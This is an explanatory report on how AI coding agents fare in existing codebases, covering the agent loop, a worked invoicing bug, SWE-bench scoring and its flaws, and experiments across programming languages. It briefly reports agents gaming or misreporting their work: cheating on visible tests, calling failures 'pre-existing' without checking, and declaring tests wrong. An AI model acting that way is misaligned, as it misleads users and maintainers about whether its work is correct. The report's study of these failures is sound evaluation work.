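# AI coding agents in existing codebases: how success varies by language and ecosystem

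## What a coding agent does in an existing codebase

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project, edits its files, runs its tests and submits the result as a proposed change. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each pairs a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and context and limits what it may do. Much of the work for these agents is in existing code, since maintenance often accounts for about two-thirds of software's lifetime cost, according to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 papers.

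How well an agent does in an existing codebase depends on the programming language, the build tools, the library versions, the project's size and age, and its maintainers' habits. These factors tend to vary together (a twenty-year-old C++ program differs from a new Python one in all of them), so it is hard to attribute a failure to any one. Models also change so fast that a success rate means little without a model name and a date.

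### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, the current directory and the user's request. The model can reply with a tool call, such as one to list the files in a directory. The harness then runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model instead replies with a message to the user. The research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) implements the whole loop in 18 lines of code.

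A coding agent works in a loop, with the model picking each action based on the last result. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* names three phases, gathering context, acting and verifying, but their steps have no preset order. Other systems fix the order in advance. Jiang and colleagues found these pipelines about as effective as agents under matched conditions, and cheaper. Agents have the highest scores, but they also tend to have the newest models, so the survey does not attribute those scores to the loop alone.

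The model works only from what the prompt contains, so the prompt grows with every step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may not survive this kind of compaction, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a context file in the repository (the project's files and their history). The harness loads this file every session.

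The amount of work in a run varies widely. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) reports that on 110 Python tasks from spring 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per task, while Claude Opus 4.8, at a very high effort setting and in a different harness, averaged 54.4. The paper also compares 60 pairs of agents with the same harness, different models and almost identical success rates, and the two agents in every pair worked in measurably different ways. Opus 4.8 reviewed the state of its changes after the last edit in 12.7 percent of runs at the low effort setting and 66.8 percent at the very high one.

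### One bug report, step by step

Suppose a user of a small Python invoicing program opens an issue, which is a bug report or request on the project's public page. The invoice shows a total of 90.06 for three items at 33.35 each with a 10 percent discount, but the user calculates 90.045, which rounds to 90.05. The program's total is higher because it rounds each discounted line from 30.015 up to 30.02 before adding the lines.

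The agent knows none of this yet. It searches the project for "discount" and gets hits in forty files: the web form, the sales reports, the translations. If it never opens the file that computes totals, the run fails. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 runs by GPT-5 and Qwen3 models with the developers' own fixes and sorted the failures by where the agent went wrong. On Python bug reports, in the SWE-agent harness, GPT-5 missed the right files in 6.7 percent of its failures. On a set that mixed Python with Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, it missed them in 18.8 percent, and in another 41.3 percent it opened the right files but never looked at the right functions. The two sets draw on different projects, so language may be only part of the reason for the difference.

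The agent then forms a hypothesis. In our example, it reads the function that adds up the lines and concludes that the rounding happens too early. It could just as easily have blamed the way the computer stores decimal numbers and started rewriting that. Mistakes like this happen early and are hard to see. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by 2025 models on command-line tasks. Half the runs had made the decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12, but the first outward sign of trouble came around step 16. The bug may also have been fixed already. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tests this situation by starting agents in a repository that already contains the correct fix, or half of one.

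The agent then deletes the rounding of each line and applies Python's built-in `round` to the total. This gives 90.04, because `round` rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit. The agent sees the wrong figure, searches again and finds the project's own function, `to_cents`, which rounds halves up. Using `to_cents` gives a total of 90.05.

On Python, the stronger models in Kim and colleagues' data failed mostly at editing. In 68.1 percent of GPT-5's failures, the agent changed the right functions but still produced a wrong fix. Across all seven models, there were 914 such failures, and in the largest group (39.7 percent) the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or broke its own progress. In five of these runs, the agent wrote exactly the developers' fix and later destroyed it. All five fixes passed the tests when Kim and colleagues recovered them.

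Before the agent can run any tests, it has to install the libraries that the project depends on and, in many languages, compile the code. If an installation fails and the agent cannot repair it, the agent has to edit without test results, which are its main source of feedback. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) describes the usual cycle as inspecting, patching, testing and revising.

In our example the build works, but an old test now fails. The program also exports invoices, and the export file contains 30.015 where the test expects 30.02. The agent can read the error and round the amounts in the export as well, or it can declare the failure unrelated or older than its own change and stop. Running the same test on the untouched code would show whether the failure is older than the change. *FeatureArc* (2026) classifies agents' runs by whether a claim that a failure is "pre-existing" is supported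 by such a baseline run, was never checked, or contradicts the rest of the record.

Suppose the agent repairs the export and all tests pass. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer of the project can merge or close. The model decided when to stop, and that decision can be a poor guide to whether the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs over 50 tasks in which one model submitted work every time and an outside check accepted 44 percent of it.

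A problem remains that no test catches. The printed invoice shows three lines of 30.02, which add up to 90.06, but gives the total as 90.05. Perhaps somebody deliberately rounded each line years ago so that customers could check the column by hand, and never wrote down why.

### Why existing code is harder than an empty project

A coding agent sets the conventions in an empty project, but an existing codebase already has its own, and many of them are unwritten. In the case study *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), the agent carried over the rules that the old code stated outright, such as validation checks, but dropped others. One of the dropped rules blocked the deletion of certain consumption codes. It depended partly on a setting that the program loaded from its database at startup, so someone reading only the deletion code could easily miss it.

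Existing codebases can also be very large. The Python codebases in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) averaged 438,000 lines outside their tests, and the average fix changed 32.8 lines. The rest of the code has to keep working, and a good test suite helps with that only for behaviour that somebody thought to test.

The remaining difficulty is house style, which can be more than a matter of taste, as `to_cents` shows. Existing code can also be inconsistent or conflict with what the user now wants. In an example from *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), an agent must add an endpoint to a web service whose existing code returns identifiers as numbers. Other parts of the project may return them differently, and a new instruction overrides the numeric form. The agent can either match the existing code and disobey the instruction, or obey it and make the service less consistent.

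Few studies directly measure how much harder it is for coding agents to work in existing code than to write new code. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents generally scored lower on tasks that adapt an old codebase than on tasks that build something from scratch. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, and the paper does not present it as one.

### Languages, builds and libraries

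Some of the difficulties an agent faces depend on the programming language. A compiler must translate C, C++, Rust or Go code before it can run, whereas an interpreter runs Python or JavaScript directly. Languages also differ in when they check types, the kinds of value (such as a number or a piece of text) that a variable may hold. Statically typed languages such as Java and Rust check types before the program runs, while in dynamically typed languages such as Python, a mismatch shows up only when the program reaches the faulty line. TypeScript is JavaScript with static types added.

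The language affects where an agent gets feedback. If our agent had called `to_cent` by mistake, Python would have raised an error only if a test ran that line, whereas a Rust compiler would have rejected the program at once. A compiler can therefore catch mistakes that a thin test suite misses, but one error anywhere may keep the agent from running anything.

Languages also differ in how they manage memory. Most have a garbage collector, which frees memory the program no longer uses. In C, and in much C++ code, the programmer has to free it. Forgetting to do so wastes memory, and freeing it twice can corrupt other data, possibly without any test failing. Rust uses neither method. Its compiler enforces three rules, listed in the Rust Project's *What Is Ownership?*: each value has an owner, it has only one owner at a time, and the program drops the value when the owner goes out of scope. If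 the code assigns a piece of text from variable `s1` to `s2`, a later line that uses `s1` will not compile. An agent that changes which variable owns a value in one function may therefore have to repair every function that calls it.

A language's ecosystem also includes its tooling. A build tool compiles the parts of a project in the right order, and a package manager downloads the outside libraries, or dependencies, that the project needs. Rust has one standard program, Cargo, for both jobs, but C++ has no such standard. Heise's *C++ Developers Use AI More Often, But Remain Skeptical* reports that in a Standard C++ Foundation survey (2026), 81.9 percent of developers named the build tool CMake, 46.2 percent Ninja, 33.5 percent MSBuild and 30.7 percent Make or its relative nmake. The figures overlap because many people use several tools. In an AI-written summary of the free-text answers,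 a standard package manager tops the wish list. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, found that 36 percent of C++ developers get libraries through a system package manager, 35 percent make the library's source part of their own build, 24 percent compile libraries separately, and 22 percent download them ready-made. An agent working in a C++ project has to find out which build tools and which of these methods the project uses.

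A new version of a library may rename or remove functions, changing its API, the set of functions and types it offers to other code. Projects protect themselves by version pinning, which means recording the exact version they use. But the model learned from public code written over many years for many versions, so it may write a call that is correct for a version other than the pinned one.

### How a merged fix becomes a test score

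Most published success rates are based on tests. Jimenez and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2023, using tasks from 12 Python projects. The best model of the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. A search program picked the files, and the model wrote its fix from them without working in a loop.

SWE-bench draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests. It considers only those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. For each candidate, the new tests were run once without the developer's fix and once with it. Candidates were dropped if no test went from failing to passing, or if there were installation or runtime errors.

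To apply this method to the invoicing bug, evaluators restore the project to just before the human fix and give the agent the issue text. The developer's new test, which expects 90.05, is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. The export test passes on both and checks that existing behaviour still works. The agent does not see the scoring tests. A task counts as resolved only if every test of both kinds passes on the agent's version, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

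Benchmark scores depend on the quality of the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks from a hand-checked subset of 500, choosing ones that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The flawed tasks make up about a sixth of the subset, not counting any flaws in the tasks that weren't audited. Some tests rejected correct fixes. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for more than the issue described. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the issue described one bug, but the tests covered three. Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix.

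Jiang and colleagues note that weak tests also accept wrong fixes. Even so, 76.4 percent of the papers in their survey report a resolve rate, and resolve rates keep rising. Jiang and colleagues give a rate of 80.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and more demanding benchmark.

The method also limits which code gets measured, because a project qualifies only if it installs cleanly and its developers write tests alongside their fixes. JetBrains found that 37 percent of C++ developers write no unit tests (tests of single pieces of a program), so much C++ code can never enter such a benchmark, and the code that does is probably better maintained than the rest.

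### What "success" can mean

Our invoicing change passes its tests, but a maintainer might not merge it because the lines on the invoice no longer add up to the total. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes by agents from 2024 and 2025, even after adjusting for how often they rejected human fixes.

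The share of changes that maintainers actually merged is a separate measure. A study can have reviewers judge every change, but in a live project a good change may go unread or lose out to someone else's fix. The merged share is also calculated only from changes that people chose to submit, which are likely to be easier than the average task.

A merged change can still cause problems later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) measures one such effect by giving agents the same later tasks in two versions of a project, one with the developers' earlier changes and one with the agent's own. Over 1,996 paired tasks, the agents' resolution rate was 14.0 percentage points lower when they built on their own work, and the gap widened with each change they inherited. The gap came mainly from tests that their earlier changes had left failing,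 rather than from code that was harder to work on.

Finally, agents use computing resources, and people spend time waiting for them and reviewing their results. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites measurements in which failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones. If a share *p* of attempts succeeds, a success uses *s* resources and a failure uses *f*, then each solved task uses *s* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p* on average. In the extreme case, where a failure uses four times as much as a success, a solved task uses twice as much as a single successful run at a success rate of 80 percent, and five times as much at 50 percent. A moderate difference in success rate between two languages can therefore lead to a large difference in computing costs, even without counting the time spent reviewing failures.

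## The same task in different languages

Giving agents the same task and changing only the programming language they write in can separate the effect of the language from everything that varies with it. Two experiments from 2026 did this with recent agents. In both, the stronger models nearly always succeeded, and the language mainly affected how much work they had to do.

### Why the language might matter

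Models learn to program largely from public code, and some languages have far more of it than others. AI companies rarely publish what they train on, so researchers estimate the proportions from open collections. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a large collection that, after filtering, has about 200 GB each of Java and JavaScript and 192 GB of Python, but only 49 GB of TypeScript, 26 GB of Go, 23 GB of Ruby and 12 GB of Rust. OCaml, a statically typed language with a small following, is not among the 32 languages the paper lists. An earlier collection from the same project had about 1 GB of OCaml, compared with 60 GB of Python, according to *StarCoder* (2023).

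These volumes are rough. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the team behind The Stack v3, v2's successor, found a bug that had made v2 discard more files than intended. v3 also includes code up to August 2025, about two years more than v2.

Another possible reason is the error messages an agent gets back. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving models a compiler cut syntax errors by 75 percent and references to undefined names by 87 percent.

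Some languages also need more text to express the same program. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and providers charge by the token. How verbose a language looks depends on how length is measured. In *CRUSTPairs* (2026), which pairs solutions to the same contest problems, the Rust programs are typically about 1.5 times as long as the C programs in characters, but slightly shorter in lines. *Behind Python* (2026) counts lines for five programs written in several languages and gets 406 for both C and Python, 474 for Rust and 541 for Go.

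Finally, good documentation may help, because models learn from it and agents can look things up in it. None of the experiments below varies documentation quality, so its effect is still uncertain.

If verbosity is the problem, the extra cost should come from the length of the finished program. If the model doesn't know the language well, the extra cost should come from failed compilations and rewrites.

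### A hundred contest problems in four languages

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) had five models solve the same 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. The title is a joke about tokenmaxxing, the practice of using up tokens to look productive. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The researchers chose only problems where the program reads some input and prints an answer, so that any language would work.

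All runs used the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent, with a limit of 40 turns and ten minutes. Rust and OCaml came with a working build configuration. Unlike in SWE-bench, the agent could see all the tests and had a script to run them. Wu and colleagues consider this realistic, since programmers don't hide their tests from their agents. Seeing the tests also makes cheating easier, but they found only two cases, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem.

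The table shows the share of problems on which the agent at some point wrote a program that passed every test. The last three columns show output tokens relative to Python on the same problem.

| Model | Solved, Python | Solved, OCaml | Java tokens | Rust tokens | OCaml tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 62% | 0.85× | 1.07× | 1.44× |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84% | 77% | 1.21× | 1.20× | 1.69× |
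| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 99% | 1.34× | 1.57× | 1.54× |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 97% | 1.30× | 1.36× | 1.30× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 95% | 1.18× | 1.16× | 1.28× |

Accuracy hardly depended on the language, except that Gemma, a small model, did much worse in OCaml. Every model used more tokens in OCaml than in Python, between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many. GLM and GPT-5.5 used slightly more in Rust than in OCaml. Gemma's token figures for Java and Rust are too uncertain to tell apart from its figure for Python.

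The ratios come from a mixed-effects model, a standard way to compare conditions when the same items appear in each. It has the form

log(tokens) = baseline + language effect + problem effect + noise.

The problem effect gives each problem its own baseline token count, so a hard problem does not count against the language. It is a "random" effect because the statistical model treats the 100 problems as a sample from a larger population. The statistical model uses the logarithm of the token count, so a language effect multiplies the count by a fixed ratio. For Qwen, the language effect for OCaml is about 0.525, and e to the power 0.525 is 1.69. A problem that takes Qwen 2,000 tokens in Python should take about 3,380 in OCaml, and one that takes 20,000 should take about 33,800. Differences between problems were far larger than differences between languages and explained between 73 and 97 percent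 of the variation, depending on the AI model.

This kind of ratio describes the typical problem and can be a poor guide to total token use. Qwen's median run used 3.0 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, but its average run used only 1.12 times as many. A few very hard problems account for much of the total, and they take many tokens in any language. The ten-minute limit may also narrow the gap by cutting off the longest runs. For Sonnet, the order reverses. Across the 100 problems, it averaged 5,630 output tokens per problem in Python, 5,338 in OCaml and 4,333 in Rust.

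### Where the extra tokens go

Wu and colleagues also ran the tests on every intermediate version of every program, which shows what the agents did between the first attempt and the last. The length of the finished program explains very little of the difference in token use between languages. Across the three models with public weights, the median final program was 190 tokens long in Python, 272 in OCaml, 276 in Java and 303 in Rust, while the median run used 2,548 tokens in Python and 6,706 in OCaml.

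Much of the difference came from repeated compile errors. Of Gemma's failed OCaml programs, 92 percent failed to compile, so the model rarely got feedback on its algorithm. It often rewrote a program without changing any test result, and 31 percent of these rewrites returned to a version it had already tried. On one problem it repeated this cycle 14 times with the same algorithm before it identified the type error and passed every test. Stronger models had the same trouble to a lesser degree. GPT-5.5's first program passed every test on 90 of the 100 Python problems, while at least 27 of its OCaml runs started with a program that failed.

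Some agents put off using the unfamiliar language by working in Python first. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27 percent of the OCaml problems, 19 percent of the Rust problems and 18 percent of the Java problems, sometimes for a quick calculation and sometimes to work out the whole solution. On one hard problem, Sonnet spent 23 turns exploring in Python and then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests the first time. This is a sensible way to work, but it makes the OCaml run more expensive.

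Agents also kept rewriting programs that already worked. Gemma did this the most, spending a median of 3,628 tokens after its first correct Python program. On one problem it had the right answer by the second turn but kept revising it until time ran out and never submitted. Gemma rewrote working programs most often in Python, which raises the Python baseline, so its ratio of 1.44 probably understates how much harder OCaml was for it.

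### A small Git in thirteen languages

In March 2026, Yusuke Endoh reported a test with a larger task in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* Endoh had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, build a simplified version of Git, the version control program that most software projects use. In the first phase, the agent wrote four commands, starting from an empty directory. In the second, it added four more to that code. Endoh tried 13 languages, plus Python with mypy and Ruby with Steep, which check type annotations before the code runs. Each of these 15 setups went through both phases 20 times, for a total of 600 runs.

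The table shows Endoh's averages, with the amount of public code in each language from Lozhkov and colleagues' list.

| Language | Public code (GB) | Cost, both phases | Time, new program (s) | Time, extension (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 23 | $0.36 | 33 | 40 |
| Python | 192 | $0.38 | 33 | 42 |
| JavaScript | 200 | $0.39 | 36 | 45 |
| Go | 26 | $0.50 | 48 | 54 |
| Java | 200 | $0.50 | 64 | 51 |
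| Rust | 12 | $0.54 | 54 | 60 |
| Perl | 6 | $0.55 | 84 | 46 |
| Python with mypy | – | $0.57 | 53 | 73 |
| OCaml | not listed | $0.58 | 81 | 47 |
| Lua | 15 | $0.58 | 96 | 47 |
| Scheme | not listed | $0.60 | 67 | 64 |
| TypeScript | 49 | $0.62 | 70 | 63 |
| C | 115 | $0.74 | 65 | 91 |
| Haskell | 4 | $0.74 | 74 | 100 |
| Ruby with Steep | – | $0.84 | 105 | 82 |

Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. In one of the Rust failures, the agent declared that the tests were wrong. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the languages differed in the resources the agent used. The two experiments found differences of fairly similar size, though one measured dollars and the other output tokens. Endoh's runs cost 1.3 times as much in Java as in Python, 1.4 times as much in Rust and 1.5 times as much in OCaml.

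Endoh, who is one of Ruby's developers and warns readers about that bias, suggests that dynamic typing makes a language cheaper for agents to use. The results with type checkers support this. Adding mypy raised the cost of the Python program by half, and adding Steep more than doubled the cost of the Ruby one. The annotated Python program was longer (326 lines against 235), and the agent needed about 12 turns instead of 7 in the second phase. But Perl, Lua and Scheme are also dynamically typed and cost slightly more than Go, Java and Rust, so dynamic typing alone can't explain why Ruby, Python and JavaScript are cheap.

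All the Python and Ruby runs passed their tests, with or without a type checker, so the checkers had no visible benefit. They may still have helped, since Endoh points out that the programs without type checks could contain type errors on paths that no test covers.

The second phase, in which the agent extended the program, is more relevant to existing code. OCaml took 2.5 times as long as Python on the new program but only 1.1 times as long on the extension, and Java went from 2.0 times to 1.2. Some languages need configuration files before anything works, and an agent has to set those up only once. C and Haskell did not catch up. C took twice as long as Python in the first phase and slightly more than twice as long in the second. The extension is a very mild case of maintenance, because the existing code was only 100 to 300 lines long and the same model had just written it.

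### One attempt without tools

The language affects models' success much more when they can't run their code. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models with public weights the same contest problems in 12 languages, allowing one attempt with no compiler or tests. On average, the models solved 48 percent of the problems in Python, about 44 percent in Java and C++, and less than 29 percent in Scala.

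Results differ widely between models. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4 percent of the problems in Python but only 2.8 percent in Rust. GPT-OSS-120B, at its medium effort setting, solved 71.1 percent in Python, 70.5 percent in Rust and 69.9 percent in Go, but only 54.1 percent in Scala. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a good Python score does not guarantee good results in other languages, and attribute the gap to training that concentrated on Python.

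Wu and colleagues probably saw so little of this because their agents could try again. In a one-attempt test, a Rust program with a single type error scores zero. An agent can read the compiler's message, fix the line and pass, using some extra tokens. In Chou, Liu and colleagues' *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 48.1 percent to 59.7 percent when it could see its error messages and revise three times. But the models in the agent experiments were also newer than most of those in *Multi-LCB*, and nobody has run both set-ups with the same models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to feedback.

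### The case for Elixir

Models seem to do well in Elixir, a functional language, despite its fairly small community. Chou and colleagues tested over 30 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages, again with one attempt per problem. Of the Elixir problems, 97.5 percent were solved by at least one model, the highest share for any language. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3 percent of the Elixir problems, compared with 40.3 percent of the Python problems.

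Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, by the language's creator, José Valim, gives several reasons why this might be so. One is that data in Elixir never changes after it is created. In many languages, a function that updates an invoice could also alter the customer record attached to it, and the only way to find out is to read the function. An Elixir function has to return whatever it changed as a new value, so the line that calls it shows what may be different afterwards. An agent should then need to read less code to make a safe edit.

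Valim also argues that Elixir's training data is unusually good. Developers can run the examples in the documentation as tests, so those examples are likely to be correct. The language has been on version 1 since 2014, so old code still works. He adds that the compiler reports most problems as warnings instead of errors, which lets an agent run a half-finished program. All of this is plausible, but Valim admits that the Tencent test did not involve agents, and says of agents that "we don't have the receipts".

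The benchmark score may depend heavily on how Chou and colleagues chose the problems. They translated the Elixir problems from Python, then removed every problem that a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solved in all ten attempts. In Python, this removed 25.1 percent of the problems. The weaker model fails even easy problems in languages it barely knows, so those problems stay in the benchmark and raise the scores of strong models. Chou and colleagues think this is the likely reason the top models did better in small languages.

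They also published a smaller set that leaves out most of the problems many models had solved. On that set Opus 4 scored 65.6 percent in Elixir, close to its average of 64.5 percent across all the languages. Choosing problems by how many models solved them pushes every language towards the same score, so this result doesn't quite settle whether models do better in Elixir. It does make the original lead weak evidence that they do.

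The little evidence on agents does not favour Elixir either. When a reader asked why the Git test left out Elixir, Endoh reported two trial runs, which cost $0.71 and $1.20. The two comparison runs in Ruby cost $0.38 each. Two runs are too few to rank a language, but an advantage as large as the one in the Tencent scores should have shown up.

### Does the amount of public code explain the pattern?

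The costs in Endoh's test partly fit the pattern that languages with more code are cheaper. The five cheapest languages all have more than 20 GB of public code in The Stack v2, and Haskell, with 4 GB, is among the most expensive. For the 11 of 13 languages that are also in Lozhkov and colleagues' list, the rankings by amount of code and by cheapness have a correlation of about 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With only 11 languages, that could easily be chance.

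There are large exceptions. Ruby was the cheapest language even though it has about a ninth as much public code as JavaScript. Endoh lists Ruby among the languages with "vastly more training data", but The Stack v2 does not support this. C has five times as much code as Ruby but cost twice as much. The amount of public code doesn't explain why a run costs more when the agent must also satisfy mypy, unless we assume that models have learned annotated Python much less well than ordinary Python.

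A model may also learn more from a gigabyte of one language than from a gigabyte of another. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 small models on seven languages, using the same range of data sizes for each. They then estimated how well a model with unlimited data and size could predict code in each language. C# ranked as the most predictable, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, with Python last. They attribute higher predictability to strict rules and uniform conventions, which leave fewer ways to write the same thing.

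Rust code is more predictable than Python, but agents mostly don't find it cheaper to work in. A language full of standard phrases can be easy to predict and still hard to write correctly. Yang and colleagues also found that models trained on Java and C# predicted Java about 20 percent better than models that saw the same Java data twice. Six of the seven languages, all but Python, gained from this kind of mixing. The amount of training data in a language therefore understates what a model knows about it, especially if the language resembles one with more data.

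The most direct test uses a language with hardly any public code. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents 80 short problems in each of four esoteric languages, which are languages invented as jokes or puzzles. One of them, Brainfuck, has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. The problems were simple, such as sorting numbers, and models solve them almost perfectly in Python. In the esoteric languages, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting solved 99.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 percent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7 percent and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3 percent. All six agents scored between 73 and 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

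Instead of writing Brainfuck directly, the strongest agents mostly wrote and debugged Python programs that generated it. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Describing the method to weaker agents hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems with or without the description, but 64 once it had a small library of helper code for building such generators.

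A strong agent with an interpreter can make up for having almost no training data in a language if it can program well in another one. This doesn't work for a weak agent, which fits Gemma's trouble with OCaml. But generating code this way has limited use in an existing codebase. In one Brainfuck task, Opus 4.6's handwritten attempt of 1,884 bytes failed, and its solution was a generated program of 24,500 bytes. A maintainer who has to read the change wants a few edited lines in the project's own language rather than generated code.

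### Short, self-contained and new

All of these experiments use programs that are tiny compared with real software, and the agent writes them itself. Endoh deliberately chose a task that needs no outside libraries, even replacing Git's usual hash function with a simpler custom one. Wu and colleagues supplied the build configuration. These choices make the comparisons fair, but they remove some of the main ways in which languages differ in practice. An agent on a real C++ project may spend more effort on getting the code to compile than on making the change, and contest problems have no equivalent of a project's unwritten conventions. Results from real repositories could therefore rank the languages quite differently.

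The design may be especially unfair to static typing. In a 300-line program, an agent can keep every function in context, and there are few callers to break. In a large codebase, changing what a function returns can break code in dozens of files, and a compiler lists every place where the types no longer match. Endoh accepts this objection but says a large benchmark fair to 15 set-ups would be hard to design.

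*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of work in Python and TypeScript, provides some evidence on larger projects. TypeScript's compiler reported mismatched types while the agent was still working, whereas similar mistakes in Python tended to surface later, when the program or its tests ran. When a locally run model replaced a cloud one, the study's measure of repair work rose by 38.4 percentage points in Python and 21.6 in TypeScript. Supporters of static typing would expect a smaller rise in TypeScript, but the gaps between the two languages within each period were not statistically significant.

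## Real bug reports by language

Several teams have applied SWE-bench's method to languages other than Python to test agents on real projects. The relative difficulty of the languages varies across the resulting benchmarks, and Rust has the highest score in one and the lowest in another.

### Five benchmarks in one table

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 41 projects in nine languages. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare ways of collecting training examples for coding agents, and breaks down the results by language. Its main model, which was built by training the 124-billion-parameter Ling-3.0-flash-base on 1,500 recorded runs by GLM-5.1, solved 65.7 percent of the tasks. That is some way behind the leading models. *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) lists 76.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model.

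SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, from *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is larger and newer. It contains 1,077 tasks from 431 projects, all with more than 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The fixes date from July 2025 to August 2026. The researchers ran six models in up to three harnesses: SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code.

SWE-rebench V2 is mainly a training set, with 32,079 tasks in 20 languages. To check its quality, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) drew 60 random tasks in each of five languages and gave seven models three attempts at each task.

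*MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents can write a test that reproduces a reported bug. For the invoicing bug, the agent would leave the program unchanged and write a test that fails when the total is 90.06 and passes when it is 90.05. An attempt succeeds if at least one new test behaves this way and no test fails on the developers' fixed version. The benchmark has 1,963 tasks, but the published scores come from a subset of 340.

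The fifth benchmark is SWE-bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built to be harder than the original SWE-bench. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Their paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, describes the results by language only in ranges.

The table shows one model's results for each of the first four benchmarks, with the number of tasks in brackets. The SWE-bench-Live counts cover the whole benchmark, although the models seem to have run on only part of it.

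| | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang | SWE-rebench V2 | Multi-SWT-Bench (writing tests) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | November 2026 | late 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 | September 2025 |
| Model | 124B model based on Ling-3.0 | GPT-5.5, medium effort | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 | nine models, GPT-5 best |
| Harness | OpenHands | SWE-agent | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | SWE-agent |
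| Python | – | – | 36.1% (60) | 82.5% (40) | high, some models above 30% |
| Java | 72.9% (43) | 50.0% (160) | – | 50.0% (40) | – |
| JavaScript | 71.0% (31) | 47.5% (219, with TypeScript) | 26.7% (60) | 66.7% (45) | near 0 to above 30% |
| TypeScript | 61.1% (12) | see JavaScript | – | 66.7% (45) | near 0 to above 30% |
| Go | 37.3% (42) | 34.7% (138) | 15.0% (60) | 62.2% (45) | high, some models above 30% |
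| Rust | 75.2% (43) | 28.1% (171) | 28.9% (60) | 71.1% (45) | – |
| C | 68.9% (30) | 34.8% (253, with C++) | – | 70.0% (40) | – |
| C++ | 69.4% (12) | see C | – | 52.5% (40) | – |
| C# | – | 44.9% (136) | – | – | – |
| PHP | 72.1% (43) | – | – | – | – |
| Ruby | 64.4% (44) | – | – | – | – |
| Scala | – | – | 19.4% (60) | – | – |
| All | 65.7% (300) | 40.0% (average of languages) | 25.2% (300) | 65.3% (340) | 25.9% (731, GPT-5) |

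Rust has the highest success rate of any language on SWE-bench Multilingual and the lowest for GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench-Live. Other models did better in Rust on SWE-bench-Live, but the best combination of model and harness, Gemini 3 Flash in SWE-agent, solved only 37.5 percent of Rust tasks, compared with 50.0 percent for the best combination in Java. But Claude Opus 5 had more trouble reproducing bugs in Java than in any other language tested.

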